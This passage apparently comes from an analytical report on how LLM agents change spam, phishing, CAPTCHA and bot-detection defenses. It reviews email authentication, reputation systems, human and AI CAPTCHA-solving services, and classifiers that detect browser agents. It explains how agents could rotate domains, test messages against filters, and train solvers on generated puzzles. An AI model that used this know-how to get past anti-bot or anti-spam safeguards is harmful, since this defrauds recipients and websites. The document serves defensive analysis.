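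Finally, Google and other large hosts connected their spam filters to their hosting systems. When a page's reputation fell, the host deleted the page automatically. The first versions were also too slow, and one of Hearn's projects was to build a real-time system.

With each move, spammers lost customers or money, or became dependent on a company that could shut them out. Rewriting the sales pitch didn't help with any of this. But the last step also burdened defenders, who needed the cooperation of every large host whose reputation was useful to spammers.

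### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Reputation is only useful if spammers can't send mail in the name of a domain with a good score. The original email system did nothing to prevent this. Each message has two sender addresses, the From address that the reader sees and the "envelope" address that mail servers use for delivery. SenderLedger's *What DMARC Actually Protects You From, and What It Does Not* (2026) compares the envelope address to the one on a posted parcel. The sender sets the From and envelope addresses independently, so a message can show the reader a bank's address and have a different one on the envelope.

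Three standards now deal with this problem. A domain's owner adopts them by publishing records in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains.

| Standard | What the receiving server checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the sending server is on the list published by the envelope domain | The domain's owner allows that server to send its mail |
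| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Whether a cryptographic signature matches the signing domain's public key | Someone with that domain's key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) | Whether the domain in the visible From address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The owner of the visible domain authorized the message |

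None of these checks proves that the sender is honest. If a company uses example.com, mail that an attacker sends from that domain without permission will fail DMARC. But the attacker can register example-billing.com, publish all the right records and pass every check. The *Email Authentication Paper* from the industry group MAAWG separates authentication, which establishes who takes responsibility for a message, from reputation, which comes second.

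The people who promoted SPF understood this. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, Wong included a chapter advising spammers to publish SPF records, buy their own domains, try to fool reputation services, and have hijacked computers "spam only their friends and family". Spammers went on to do all of this. In *Micorsoft's Sender ID Authentication*, an early discussion among network operators, one participant cited the security company CipherTrust as saying that more spam than legitimate mail passed SPF.

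DMARC also lets a domain's owner tell receivers whether to quarantine messages that fail, reject them or take no action. Many domains lack SPF or DMARC records. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records at 56.5 percent of 12 million domains. According to BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection*, 52.2 percent of the domains in another study had no DMARC record.

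Receivers also make exceptions for some senders. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter warned about security overrides, which are settings that let certain mail bypass a customer's usual checks. *Microsoft* (Touil, 2026), a news item on the email site SMTPedia, reports that such overrides applied to 63 percent of the emails that spoofed business services in September 2026. An LLM can't forge a DKIM signature, but an attacker doesn't need a valid one if the recipient's company lets through mail that fails the check.

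Even perfect enforcement would not stop most phishing. *PiMRef* (2025) examined an open collection of phishing emails and found that only 10 percent forged the sender's address. In the other 90 percent, attackers used accounts or domains they controlled and claimed to be someone else in the text.

### Rules for bulk senders

For years, the large providers could only encourage senders to authenticate their mail. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to do so from February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as any domain that has ever sent about 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. Such a domain must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. It should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and must never let it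 reach 0.3 percent, which is 15 reports a day for a domain that sends 5,000 messages daily.

According to Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, Yahoo sets no fixed threshold and expects anyone who regularly sends mass mail to comply. Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, and its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* require all three standards from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules.

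Unauthenticated mail declined. Google began requiring some form of authentication from every sender in 2022, before its bulk-sender rules, and Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, credited that requirement with a 75 percent drop in the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users receive. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures for the bulk-sender rules, which show a further 65 percent reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. The number of bulk senders following good security practice also rose by 50 percent.

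These figures measure compliance, not fraud. A company that fixes its neglected records reduces the count just as much as a spammer who gives up or starts to authenticate. BetaNews reports a more direct measure of fraud, the share of phishing emails that were accepted, which fell in the United States from 68.8 percent in 2023 to 14.2 percent. The study attributes the drop to strict DMARC mandates. But the starting figure can't describe phishing in general, since Gmail says it stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. The 68.8 percent probably covers only some kinds of forged mail, which DMARC ought to stop.

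The rules also have two large gaps. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so a bulk sender can comply while asking receivers to do nothing about forgeries. Google's rules also don't apply to mail sent to Workspace accounts, which are business mailboxes that receive a good deal of BEC.

### What an LLM agent still needs

An attacker with an LLM can send a different text to every recipient, but the domain, the sending address and the link still have reputations. In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign whose attachment contained code that an LLM had probably written. The code disguised its purpose with invisible charts and long strings of business terms. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) explains that the disguise made little difference. The emails came from a small business's hijacked mailbox, which should have helped them get through, but the attachment led to a domain already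 linked to phishing. The attacker had also used the familiar trick of addressing each email to its own sender and hiding the real recipients. As in Hearn's day, reusing one bad domain exposed the rest of the campaign. This is a single case that Microsoft caught, so it can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

Gmail's linked reputations worked partly because spammers were careless and forgot to change something, though the defense otherwise rests on a structural advantage. An agent would probably help the attacker avoid such mistakes, since it can replace every known feature before each campaign. It can also send test messages to its own mailboxes and adjust whatever seems to get them blocked. Taylor and colleagues warned against sorting users' spam folders by score because spammers were already running such tests. The agent would still use up a domain and an address for each campaign,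 so rotation would cost money even if the labor were free.

The price of a domain matters much less when each victim is worth a lot. Suppose a fraud nets $10,000 from one in 10,000 recipients. Each delivered message is worth $1, so a $10 domain pays for itself after ten messages instead of 111,000. No system that waits for reports can react within ten messages. Attackers who write to a few dozen well-chosen people from each domain never become bulk senders, so the 0.3 percent limit doesn't affect them. Before LLMs, the work of choosing and writing to those people kept this kind of attack rare.

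### Attacks that need only a reply

The argument that a link must work doesn't apply to messages without one. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter describes an attacker who wrote to more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours on June 1, 2026. In some messages, the attacker posed as a sales executive and asked for lists of unpaid customer invoices. In others, the attacker posed as the company's CEO or president and asked payroll to change the account that received that executive's salary. None of the messages contained a malicious link or attachment. The attacker sent them through Amazon's bulk email service from a Slovak domain with DKIM set up, so they passed SPF and DKIM.

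Microsoft attributes the scale to an ordinary script that filled in names and addresses, and mentions no LLM. Each organization received 1.6 messages on average, too few for any one to notice a campaign. Microsoft could see the pattern because it handles mail for so many organizations. But the campaign was over in 164 minutes, so a filter that took hours to update its scores would have been too late to stop it.

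Even here, the attacker needed an address to receive replies. The reply addresses used imitation domains such as j-gmails.com, which a filter can score just as it scores links. An attacker can avoid this by using a free mailbox at a real provider, whose domain has an excellent reputation. Only the provider can then close the account.

Opening messages also contain little else for a filter to check. In the second quarter of 2026, 87 to 92 percent of first BEC messages were generic outreach such as "Are you at your desk?" In *A Green Pass Proves Less Than You Think*, Kleppestø (2026) describes a message that asked a friendly question about winning more clients, contained no links, and passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the recipient replies, the attacker becomes a previous correspondent, whom filters tend to trust more.

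### Hijacked mailboxes and trusted services

Attackers can also use a reputation that someone else has earned. Around 2010, when Gmail's defenses had made older methods unprofitable, some spammers began to break into huge numbers of accounts and send spam to the owners' contacts. Hearn led the team that fought them, which took about two and a half years to get the problem under control. In 2014 he considered the spam war won from Gmail's point of view, "for now, at least".

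Hijacked accounts are common again. The email security company VIPRE analyzed 1.8 billion emails from the first quarter of 2026. Williams (2026), in *VIPRE report says attackers shift to trusted services*, reports that 33 percent of the commercial spam came from compromised accounts and 32 percent from free email services. KnowBe4's *Most Phishing Attacks Abuse Trusted Services* (2026) gives the same figures for phishing instead. Either way, about two thirds of the messages came from senders that a filter can't simply block. Williams also reports that attackers are moving from newly registered domains to established platforms as detection improves, which suggests that domain reputation still works against attackers who use their own domains.

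A hijacked business mailbox also gives the attacker its owner's working relationships. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* describes attackers in 2025 who used one compromised account to phish colleagues and then partner companies. Darktrace's *Out of character* recounts a similar case, in which the emails came from a supplier's real account and linked to a well-known file-sharing site. Microsoft's filter rated them as not spam because the domain, the sending address and the link were all legitimate and scored well.

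Links can also borrow a reputation. VIPRE found that more than 89 percent of phishing URLs abused legitimate sites, often through open redirects, which are links that begin with a trusted domain and then forward the visitor to an address given at the end. The final page still has to work, so a filter can follow the link and score that page, although some attackers use a CAPTCHA to block the filter's scanner.

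Trusted services can send the phishing message. *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case in which people received a genuine Dell order confirmation for $736.09 of software they hadn't bought. The attacker had typed "Helpline" and a phone number into the shipping address, and Dell's system included them in the email it sent from Dell's own domain. Two such campaigns, through Dell and Staples, sent about 1,400 messages. Cisco Talos counted more than 25 legitimate platforms that attackers had abused similarly within a year. Brown, also of Talos, found phishing in notifications from GitHub and Jira, and Mimecast's *Amazon Password Reset Callback Campaign Exploits Legitimate Notification Infrastructure* describes a scam phone number in Amazon's password-recovery emails.

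These attacks resemble the spam blogs of the 2000s, and the remedy is similar. A filter can't block Dell, so the company itself has to reject phone numbers entered in a field meant for an address, as Talos recommends. But every platform that sends automatic emails has to do the same. An LLM agent could try the forms on thousands of websites to find the ones that don't, which would once have been tedious work for a person.

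### The cost to small senders

A common objection to reputation systems is that they favor large companies. A provider needs to see a lot of mail, both legitimate and spam, to calculate good scores, so a small provider can't build a system like Gmail's. According to Metro, Taylor hoped that a third party would offer something similar for everyone to use. Singaraju and Kang (2007) proposed in *RepuScore* that organizations pool their records of senders' past behavior. Pooling makes the data available to small providers, but it also gives attackers another place to submit false reports.

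Small senders have a different problem, which is that their mail may be refused because of the IP address it comes from. Microsoft says Outlook.com may not accept mail from dynamic IP addresses, which change over time and are what most homes have, so someone who runs a mail server at home may be refused. A small company that rents a server may get an address that a spammer used before. In a notice to senders, Microsoft has also acknowledged an issue that could temporarily raise the rejection rate for some IP addresses.

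Stricter authentication also produces false positives. When a university forwards mail sent to an alumni address, the message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list. ACM Queue described this problem when SPF was new. In a comment on *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft's announcement of its 2025 rules, one reader complained that a ticket seller's verification email never arrived. The reader had given the seller a personal address, in use for over 20 years, that forwards to Outlook.com. Another reader learned of an important message from a journal only because a collaborator who used Gmail had received it. These are anecdotes, and the readers diagnosed the cause themselves, but nobody knows how many other people lost messages without noticing.

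Many small senders avoid these problems by paying a bulk email service to send their mail. They benefit from the service's reputation, as long as the service keeps spammers out. The June 2026 attacker used Amazon's service in the same way.

Providers could make low-volume attacks harder by treating every unfamiliar domain as suspect, for example by delaying its first messages. That would remove much of the advantage attackers get from using a new domain. But it would also delay the first email from every new business, and the provider would still face the learning problem Hearn describes, that it has to show some messages to someone before it can tell which senders are honest.

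## CAPTCHAs: tests that machines were expected to fail

A spammer who wants thousands of mailboxes needs a program to fill in the registration forms. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to stop such programs and let people through. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the classic version, visitors have to type a distorted word.

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) set out a theory of tests that machines were expected to fail. One of its examples is a November 1999 poll in which the website Slashdot asked for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. A more serious problem was that bots were signing up for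 thousands of free email accounts every minute. Yahoo used one of the team's tests to keep them out.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography. They based CAPTCHAs on unsolved problems in AI, just as cryptographers rely on problems that experts believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers.

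Under their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η could be used to solve a hard AI problem. A problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree it is difficult. The attacker may know exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle.

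"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" described CAPTCHAs as a win-win situation, because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. But progress in reading distorted text benefits AI researchers and does little to help a website full of bots.

Like Graham with his spam filter, von Ahn and colleagues knew which attacker limitation their defense relied on. They noted that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. They were less worried by this because a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time a visitor has to answer. If a program solved one problem, websites could switch to another. Websites could also repeat a test to widen a small gap between people and programs, since a program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. Both remedies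 require problems that people solve better than programs do.

### From distorted words to invisible scores

Distorted text lasted about a decade as a defense against bots. By 2014, automated tools could read it with over 99 percent accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). *Broken Gates* (2026) reports that ordinary speech recognition software defeated the audio versions.

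Websites moved to image grids. Visitors to sites that used Google's reCAPTCHA, by far the most common CAPTCHA service, had to click every square that showed a bus or a traffic light. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists the attacks that followed. A program from 2016 solved about 71 percent of these challenges, and one from 2020 solved 83 percent. In 2024 a program by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer passed every session, although it needed a real user's cookies and simulated mouse movements to avoid suspicion.

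The next tests required some reasoning, such as rotating an object until it points the right way. *CaptchaAgent* (2026), which describes a recent solver for several kinds of CAPTCHA, calls this a shift from "hard-to-read" to "hard-to-reason" problems. Attackers still had to build a solver for each kind of puzzle, and a vendor could easily make that solver useless by changing the puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Halligan, a solver built on a general vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Halligan weakened the vendors' defense by solving 60.7 percent of puzzles from 26 families without training on any of them.

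Less than a year later, the leading general models solved many logic puzzles almost every time. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed an animal-selection puzzle 100 percent of the time. On "Bingo", in which the visitor swaps two grid squares to complete a line, models passed 80 to 90 percent of the time.

Some versions of reCAPTCHA show no puzzle and score each visitor based on background signals. In the website workflow that *Broken Gates* studied, this score depended on whether the browser had a lasting identity, which an agent can supply without behaving like a person.

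### Paying people to solve them

Long before any of this, spammers had a simpler way to get past CAPTCHAs. They paid people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this business by buying from eight solving services and signing up as workers for two of them.

In one typical case, a program for opening Gmail accounts in bulk filled in the form up to the CAPTCHA, then sent the image to DeCaptcher, a service that charged $2 per 1,000 solutions. DeCaptcher forwarded the image to a worker, who earned $1 per 1,000. The worker typed the answer, and the program entered it in Gmail's form. Across all services, the median answer took 14 seconds, well within the time websites allow.

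The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and all but one answered 86 to 89 percent correctly. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010, as the services recruited in Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. To find out where the workers were, the researchers submitted images with instructions in 14 languages to enter the current time. Of the answers that gave a time, 78 percent matched China's time zone. The security company F5 later tried the work and earned about 40 cents per 1,000, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

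One of the services, Antigate, protected its own site with a kind of CAPTCHA. To keep out Westerners, it asked visitors to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic.

People also did the work more cheaply than software. Motoyama and colleagues assumed that a program to solve a new kind of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write and that workers charge 50 cents per 1,000 solved. The program would have to produce 20 million correct answers to become cheaper than the workers. That would take about 65 million attempts at 30 percent accuracy, which was realistic then. A website would notice the failures and change the test long before that. Google's reCAPTCHA changed its images within about six weeks of a report that someone had written a solver for it, and the solver's author never updated the program. The owner of one solving service called automated solving "a big waste of time".

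Motoyama and colleagues argued that CAPTCHAs reversed the usual roles in computer security. A spam filter has to recognize whatever spammers invent, but with CAPTCHAs the defender invents the challenges and the attacker has the much harder job of recognizing what they show. So in 2010 the tests were still good at stopping machines, and attackers got past them by hiring people to solve them.

### A fee of a tenth of a cent

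At $1 per 1,000, each solved CAPTCHA cost a tenth of a cent. How much this raised the cost of sending spam, *c* in the break-even condition, depended on how many messages an account could send before its provider closed it.

Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that each message advertising pills earned about $0.00001, so a spammer had to send 100 messages from an account to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA. If the provider closed the account after 50 messages, the spammer lost money. If the account lasted for 1,000 messages, it earned one cent, and the CAPTCHA cost a tenth of that. The CAPTCHA was therefore useful only if the provider closed accounts quickly.

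The fee matters even less to attackers who earn more per account. A scammer who makes 50 cents from each one, as in the earlier illustration, spends 0.2 percent of that on the fee. Motoyama and colleagues still thought CAPTCHAs were worth having, because the tests made it unprofitable to spam obscure blogs and let websites save more expensive checks, such as sending a code to a phone, for visitors who looked suspicious.

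### When programs became better than people

By 2023 CAPTCHAs no longer stopped machines reliably either. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best attacks in earlier research.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
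| reCAPTCHA, image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | Not known | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough because people and programs solved different puzzles. The human figures for text measure how often participants agreed with each other, and they rise to between 73 and 93 percent if capitalization is ignored. For the reCAPTCHA checkbox, 71 to 85 percent seems to be the share of people whom Google let through without showing them images, so it is a poor measure of people's ability to complete the task.

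Even so, programs had clearly caught up, which undermined the idea of repeating the test. If a website required three correct image grids in a row, 53 percent of people and 61 percent of programs would pass, based on the rates in the table. Each further repetition would reject a larger share of the remaining people than of the remaining programs.

CAPTCHAs also drove some people away. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants (30 percent) quit a paid task that involved solving ten of them. Few websites ask for ten, so ordinary customers probably leave less often.

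### Uneven results in 2026

Liu and colleagues tried to reopen the gap between people and machines with 27 new types of puzzle based on things that current agents do badly, such as following motion over time, counting holes in shapes, or dragging a piece to the right spot. A program generates most of the puzzles along with their answers. People solved 98.8 percent of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 percent.

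GPT-5.2's score on each puzzle type is a multiple of 20 percent, so it probably attempted only the smaller set of five puzzles per type. If so, it solved 8 of 135 puzzles, and the $3,122 run cost about $390 per solved puzzle.

The low scores partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30 percent of its trial puzzles and people solved more than 90 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a designer could still find such puzzles in early 2026, which is what website operators need to know, but it doesn't show that models fail at new puzzles in general. Many failures also came from poor handling of the page. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent examined the right area but clicked "Submit" without dragging the piece. Better agents could well overcome such failures, and newer models have already replaced all six that the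 study tested.

Reports about those newer models conflict. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) quotes a press account of a September 2026 report by Anthropic about one of its most powerful Claude models. The model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, but it kept going over the same images without choosing one, and the challenge expired. At one point it also failed to recognize that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. Schneier also cites unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, and writes that "it's hard to know what to believe right now."

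Both reports could be true, because a general model's skill varies a lot from puzzle to puzzle. Wang, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found this when they tested seven models on 18 real types of CAPTCHA. The models easily solved puzzles that mainly required recognizing something and took few actions, and they did so about as fast and cheaply as people do.

A puzzle that defeats a general model may be easy for a much simpler program. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a script for puzzles in which the visitor rotates the middle of a photo until it lines up with the rest. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote it using mathematics from the 1970s. The script solved ten out of ten puzzles, in 0.006 seconds each. An agent that can't solve such a puzzle by looking at it might be able to write a script that can.

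Models also get better at solving CAPTCHAs when they are trained on them. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026), which collected CAPTCHAs from 2,095 websites, found that a small model trained to solve them did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model it tested. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on about 160,000 worked examples, including 10,000 that showed how to recover from a mistake. Its success rate on seven types of puzzle rose from roughly 30 percent to over 80 percent. It also improved on 26 real CAPTCHAs it hadn't trained on, but less consistently.

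Chen, Zhai and colleagues made their examples with a program that generates puzzles along with the answers. Liu and colleagues generate their puzzles with the same kind of program, so anyone who has a copy can produce unlimited training data. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the code of every CAPTCHA to be public, which would now let attackers generate this data. A website can keep its generator secret, but then attackers will collect puzzles from the site instead.

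### How long a new puzzle lasts

Salman and Bicakci built a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. It combines an image classifier, which takes 4 milliseconds per square, with an open vision-language model that takes 225 milliseconds. The classifier labels a square when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the square to the larger model. The larger model's answers then become training data for the classifier, so nobody has to label images by hand.

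The solver passed all 100 sessions on Google's public demonstration page for reCAPTCHA, with a median time of 35 seconds. It got 88 percent of the puzzles right on the first try and could request a new puzzle when it failed.

The researchers also tested countermeasures that a website could use against the classifier. The website could introduce a category of picture that the classifier had never seen, or add distortions that people hardly notice. The distortions reduced the classifier's accuracy from 83 percent to zero.

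| What the website changes | Puzzles the solver needs | Images classified correctly afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Adds taxis | About 2 | 96% |
| Adds tractors | About 2 | 84% |
| Adds boats | 1 or 2 | 48% |
| Distorts the images | About 200 | 57% |

Boats were hard to classify because a yacht looks nothing like a rowboat and there were only six training images. Adding new categories also made the classifier somewhat worse at the old ones.

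In a simulated contest, the website introduced new distortions in each of 12 rounds. The classifier's accuracy fell every round, sometimes almost to zero, and retraining brought it back to between 60 and 64 percent on average. The simulation labeled the rounds as months, but a busy bot could encounter 200 puzzles in a few hours, so each change might protect a real website for much less than a month.

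The simulation favored the solver in one respect, because the website attacked only the classifier and had no information about the second model, whose accuracy hardly fell (from 79 to 75 percent). The study also covers only one family of puzzles. If a puzzle is so new that the larger model can't solve it either, as with most of those by Liu and colleagues, the classifier has no correct answers to learn from.

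Human solvers could supply them, however. In December 2009, Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA on one of its sites that asked visitors to pick out the cats among photos of cats and dogs. Within five weeks, DeCaptcher was selling solutions for $4 per 1,000, although only 47 percent were correct. At that price, 200 puzzles cost 80 cents, so someone building an automated solver could buy answers from people until there were enough to train it.

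This also changes the calculation that made automated solving unattractive in 2010. If adapting a solver costs $100 instead of $10,000 (an invented figure), it has to produce 200,000 correct answers instead of 20 million to beat workers at 50 cents per 1,000. Websites can still change their puzzles cheaply, but adapting to the changes no longer costs attackers much.

Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would offer limited protection, because attackers can pay people to solve it. DeCaptcher's workers spent 39 seconds on each set of cat and dog pictures, somewhat longer than people needed for the puzzles of Liu and colleagues. If the price were similar today, a correct answer would cost an attacker less than a cent, even after paying for the wrong ones. A new puzzle makes attackers pay that price until a program can solve it.

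### Google's QR code

In April 2026, Google launched Google Cloud Fraud Defense. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents it as a platform for checking people, bots and AI agents. When the system suspects fraud, a website can require the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone instead of answering a test.

An earlier Google post, *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025), explains the reasoning by comparing 10,000 customers who each send an AI agent to buy one item with a scalper who sends 10,000 agents to buy the entire stock. The traffic looks the same, and a test that distinguishes people from machines would block both groups of agents, so the store needs to know how many separate buyers there are.

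According to Zhen and Hamilton, the scan gives a "high-assurance attestation that a unique human is present". Device attestation normally means a signed statement from a device's hardware or operating system that the device is genuine and in an approved state. Typically, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the phone's security chip. A server sends the phone a random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A program on a rented computer has no such key, however intelligent it is.

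Google's posts don't describe the protocol or list the phones that qualify. If the challenge works in the usual way, it proves that a genuine phone took part, but not that a person was holding it or that the same person doesn't own fifty others. The presence of a "unique human" is inferred from the fact that phones cost money and most people have only one or two.

This is why Google describes the aim in economic terms. Zhen says the challenge should make automated fraud "economically unviable", and Zhen and Hamilton argue that software can't affordably fake "a unique human interacting with a unique piece of hardware". Like CAPTCHAs by 2010, the challenge only adds to an attacker's costs, but it has an advantage over puzzles because better AI doesn't make phones cheaper.

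The size of the fee depends on how often one phone can pass. Attackers can set up phone farms, racks of cheap phones controlled by a program. If a $50 phone can answer 100 challenges a day for a year, each answer costs 0.14 cents, about as much as a human solver charged in 2010. If Google accepts only one scan per phone per day, the cost rises to 14 cents. If each phone can open only three accounts in its lifetime, the cost rises to almost $17 per account. But a strict limit also affects families who share a phone, and to enforce it Google has to recognize the same phone each time it returns, which reduces privacy.

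Solving services could adapt as well. A QR code is an image, so a service could forward it to a worker who scans it with their own phone, unless Google checks that the phone is near the computer. Neither post mentions such a check. Criminals could also trick people into scanning codes for free. Motoyama and colleagues describe a botnet that made the owners of infected computers solve CAPTCHAs disguised as a Microsoft maintenance task. A limit on scans per phone would still help, because a worker who can read thousands of distorted words a day would soon reach it.

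The challenge also excludes people who have no smartphone, and it may exclude those whose phone is too old or runs an operating system Google doesn't approve. Blind people may find it hard to point a camera at a code. Puzzles excluded people too, but a website could offer an audio version, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone without an approved phone.

Another objection is that the system gives Google a lot of control. Google says its fraud intelligence already protects over 14 million domains. If many of them adopt the challenge, Google's decision about which phones count as genuine will affect who can open an account or buy something on much of the web. Google also develops Android, so it would be judging its competitors' devices along with its own. Unlike the CAPTCHAs von Ahn and colleagues proposed, which anyone could build, this system depends on one of the few companies that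 can vouch for the world's phones.

Finally, the challenge may make phishing easier. People can't read a QR code, so they have to trust the page that shows it. A phishing page can display a code that looks like Google's but leads to a fake login form. Scanning the code also moves the victim from a work computer, where the employer may block known phishing sites, to a personal phone, where the employer probably doesn't. Google can make its scanning screen hard to imitate, but people used to scanning a code whenever a website asks may not notice that a different screen has opened.

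## Telling automated behavior from human behavior

Websites can also look for bots without a test, by examining each visitor's browser, connection and behavior. Most people never notice these checks. *Broken Gates* found one of four major bot-defense services on 35,786 popular websites, and two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without a puzzle. These checks are harder to outsource than puzzles. Commercial solving services passed the older reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial but passed v3 in only 23 percent on average, probably because a worker elsewhere can solve a puzzle for a bot but can't make the bot's visit look human.

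### What each signal depends on

Any site can read a browser's screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores, which together form a fingerprint. Simple bots often have traits that don't match, such as a browser name of Chrome and a way of opening encrypted connections that Chrome never uses. The network address shows whether a visit comes from a home or a data center. Scripts on the page can record mouse movements, scrolling and the milliseconds between keystrokes. A social network can also compare its accounts' posts and the timing of their activity.

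Some of these signals catch only attackers who imitate people badly, while others reveal something that attackers can't avoid, or can avoid only by giving something else up.

| Signal | What gives a bot away | What the signal depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device traits | Traits that contradict each other or match known bot software | Poor imitation: an agent in an ordinary browser has ordinary traits |
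| Network address | A data center address, or one with a bad history | Partly unavoidable: every visitor needs an address, but home connections are for sale |
| Mouse and typing | A pointer that jumps, or text that appears all at once | Poor imitation |
| Timing | Actions too fast or too regular for a person | Mostly poor imitation, though a bot that slows down gets less done with each account |
| Repeated text | The same message from many accounts | Poor imitation: rewording used to take human labor |
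| Posting rhythm | Many accounts acting on one target at about the same time | Partly unavoidable: a campaign has a target and often a deadline |

### How current agents differ from people

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured how well browser traits and behavior identify AI agents. They built a website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, and ran seven agents through these tasks 1,000 times each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

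Browser traits were a weak signal. OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, because the fingerprint described the Mac. A classifier scored 0.82 using only browser traits and 0.999 using only behavior, on a scale that counts both misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

None of the agents moved the mouse as people do. The pointer appeared on the button at the moment of the click. Several agents pasted or inserted whole passages, and those that typed left 10 milliseconds or less between keys on average. The students typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

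All of these are ways that agents fail to imitate people, and nobody had tried to fix most of them. A pasted address works as well as a typed one, so developers have little reason to make a legitimate agent type like a person. Wang and colleagues expect the differences to shrink as agents become more humanlike, and they didn't test any agent designed to evade detection.

The near-perfect score also required training the classifier on the same tasks it was tested on. On an unfamiliar task, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised the score to at least 0.93, but this may be inflated. The agents, unlike the students, ran on a handful of test machines, so the classifier could have partly learned to recognize the machines.

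In the same study, Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one agent, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. The comparison favors their classifier because it had been trained on those seven.

Connection details can help classify a visitor before it has done much. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behavior with request timing and the way each program set up its encrypted connection. Its classifier told six kinds of agents, people and ordinary crawlers apart with 100 percent accuracy. Claude and Gemini sent almost identical network traffic but used the mouse and keyboard differently. After only three requests, though, the classifier's score was not far above 0.6, and a bot that submits one stolen password may not need many more requests.

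These laboratory results provide little evidence of how many real visitors such a detector would block. Password managers fill in forms without typing, and many blind people navigate by keyboard and leave no mouse path. A few dozen students are unlikely to include many people who browse in these ways.

### A benchmark of commercial detectors

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five commercial detectors that normally don't require users to solve a puzzle. Roundtable sells one of them, Proof of Human, so it had a stake in the results. The bots were split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents. They carried out five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form or reviewing a product, for a total of 150 sessions per detector.

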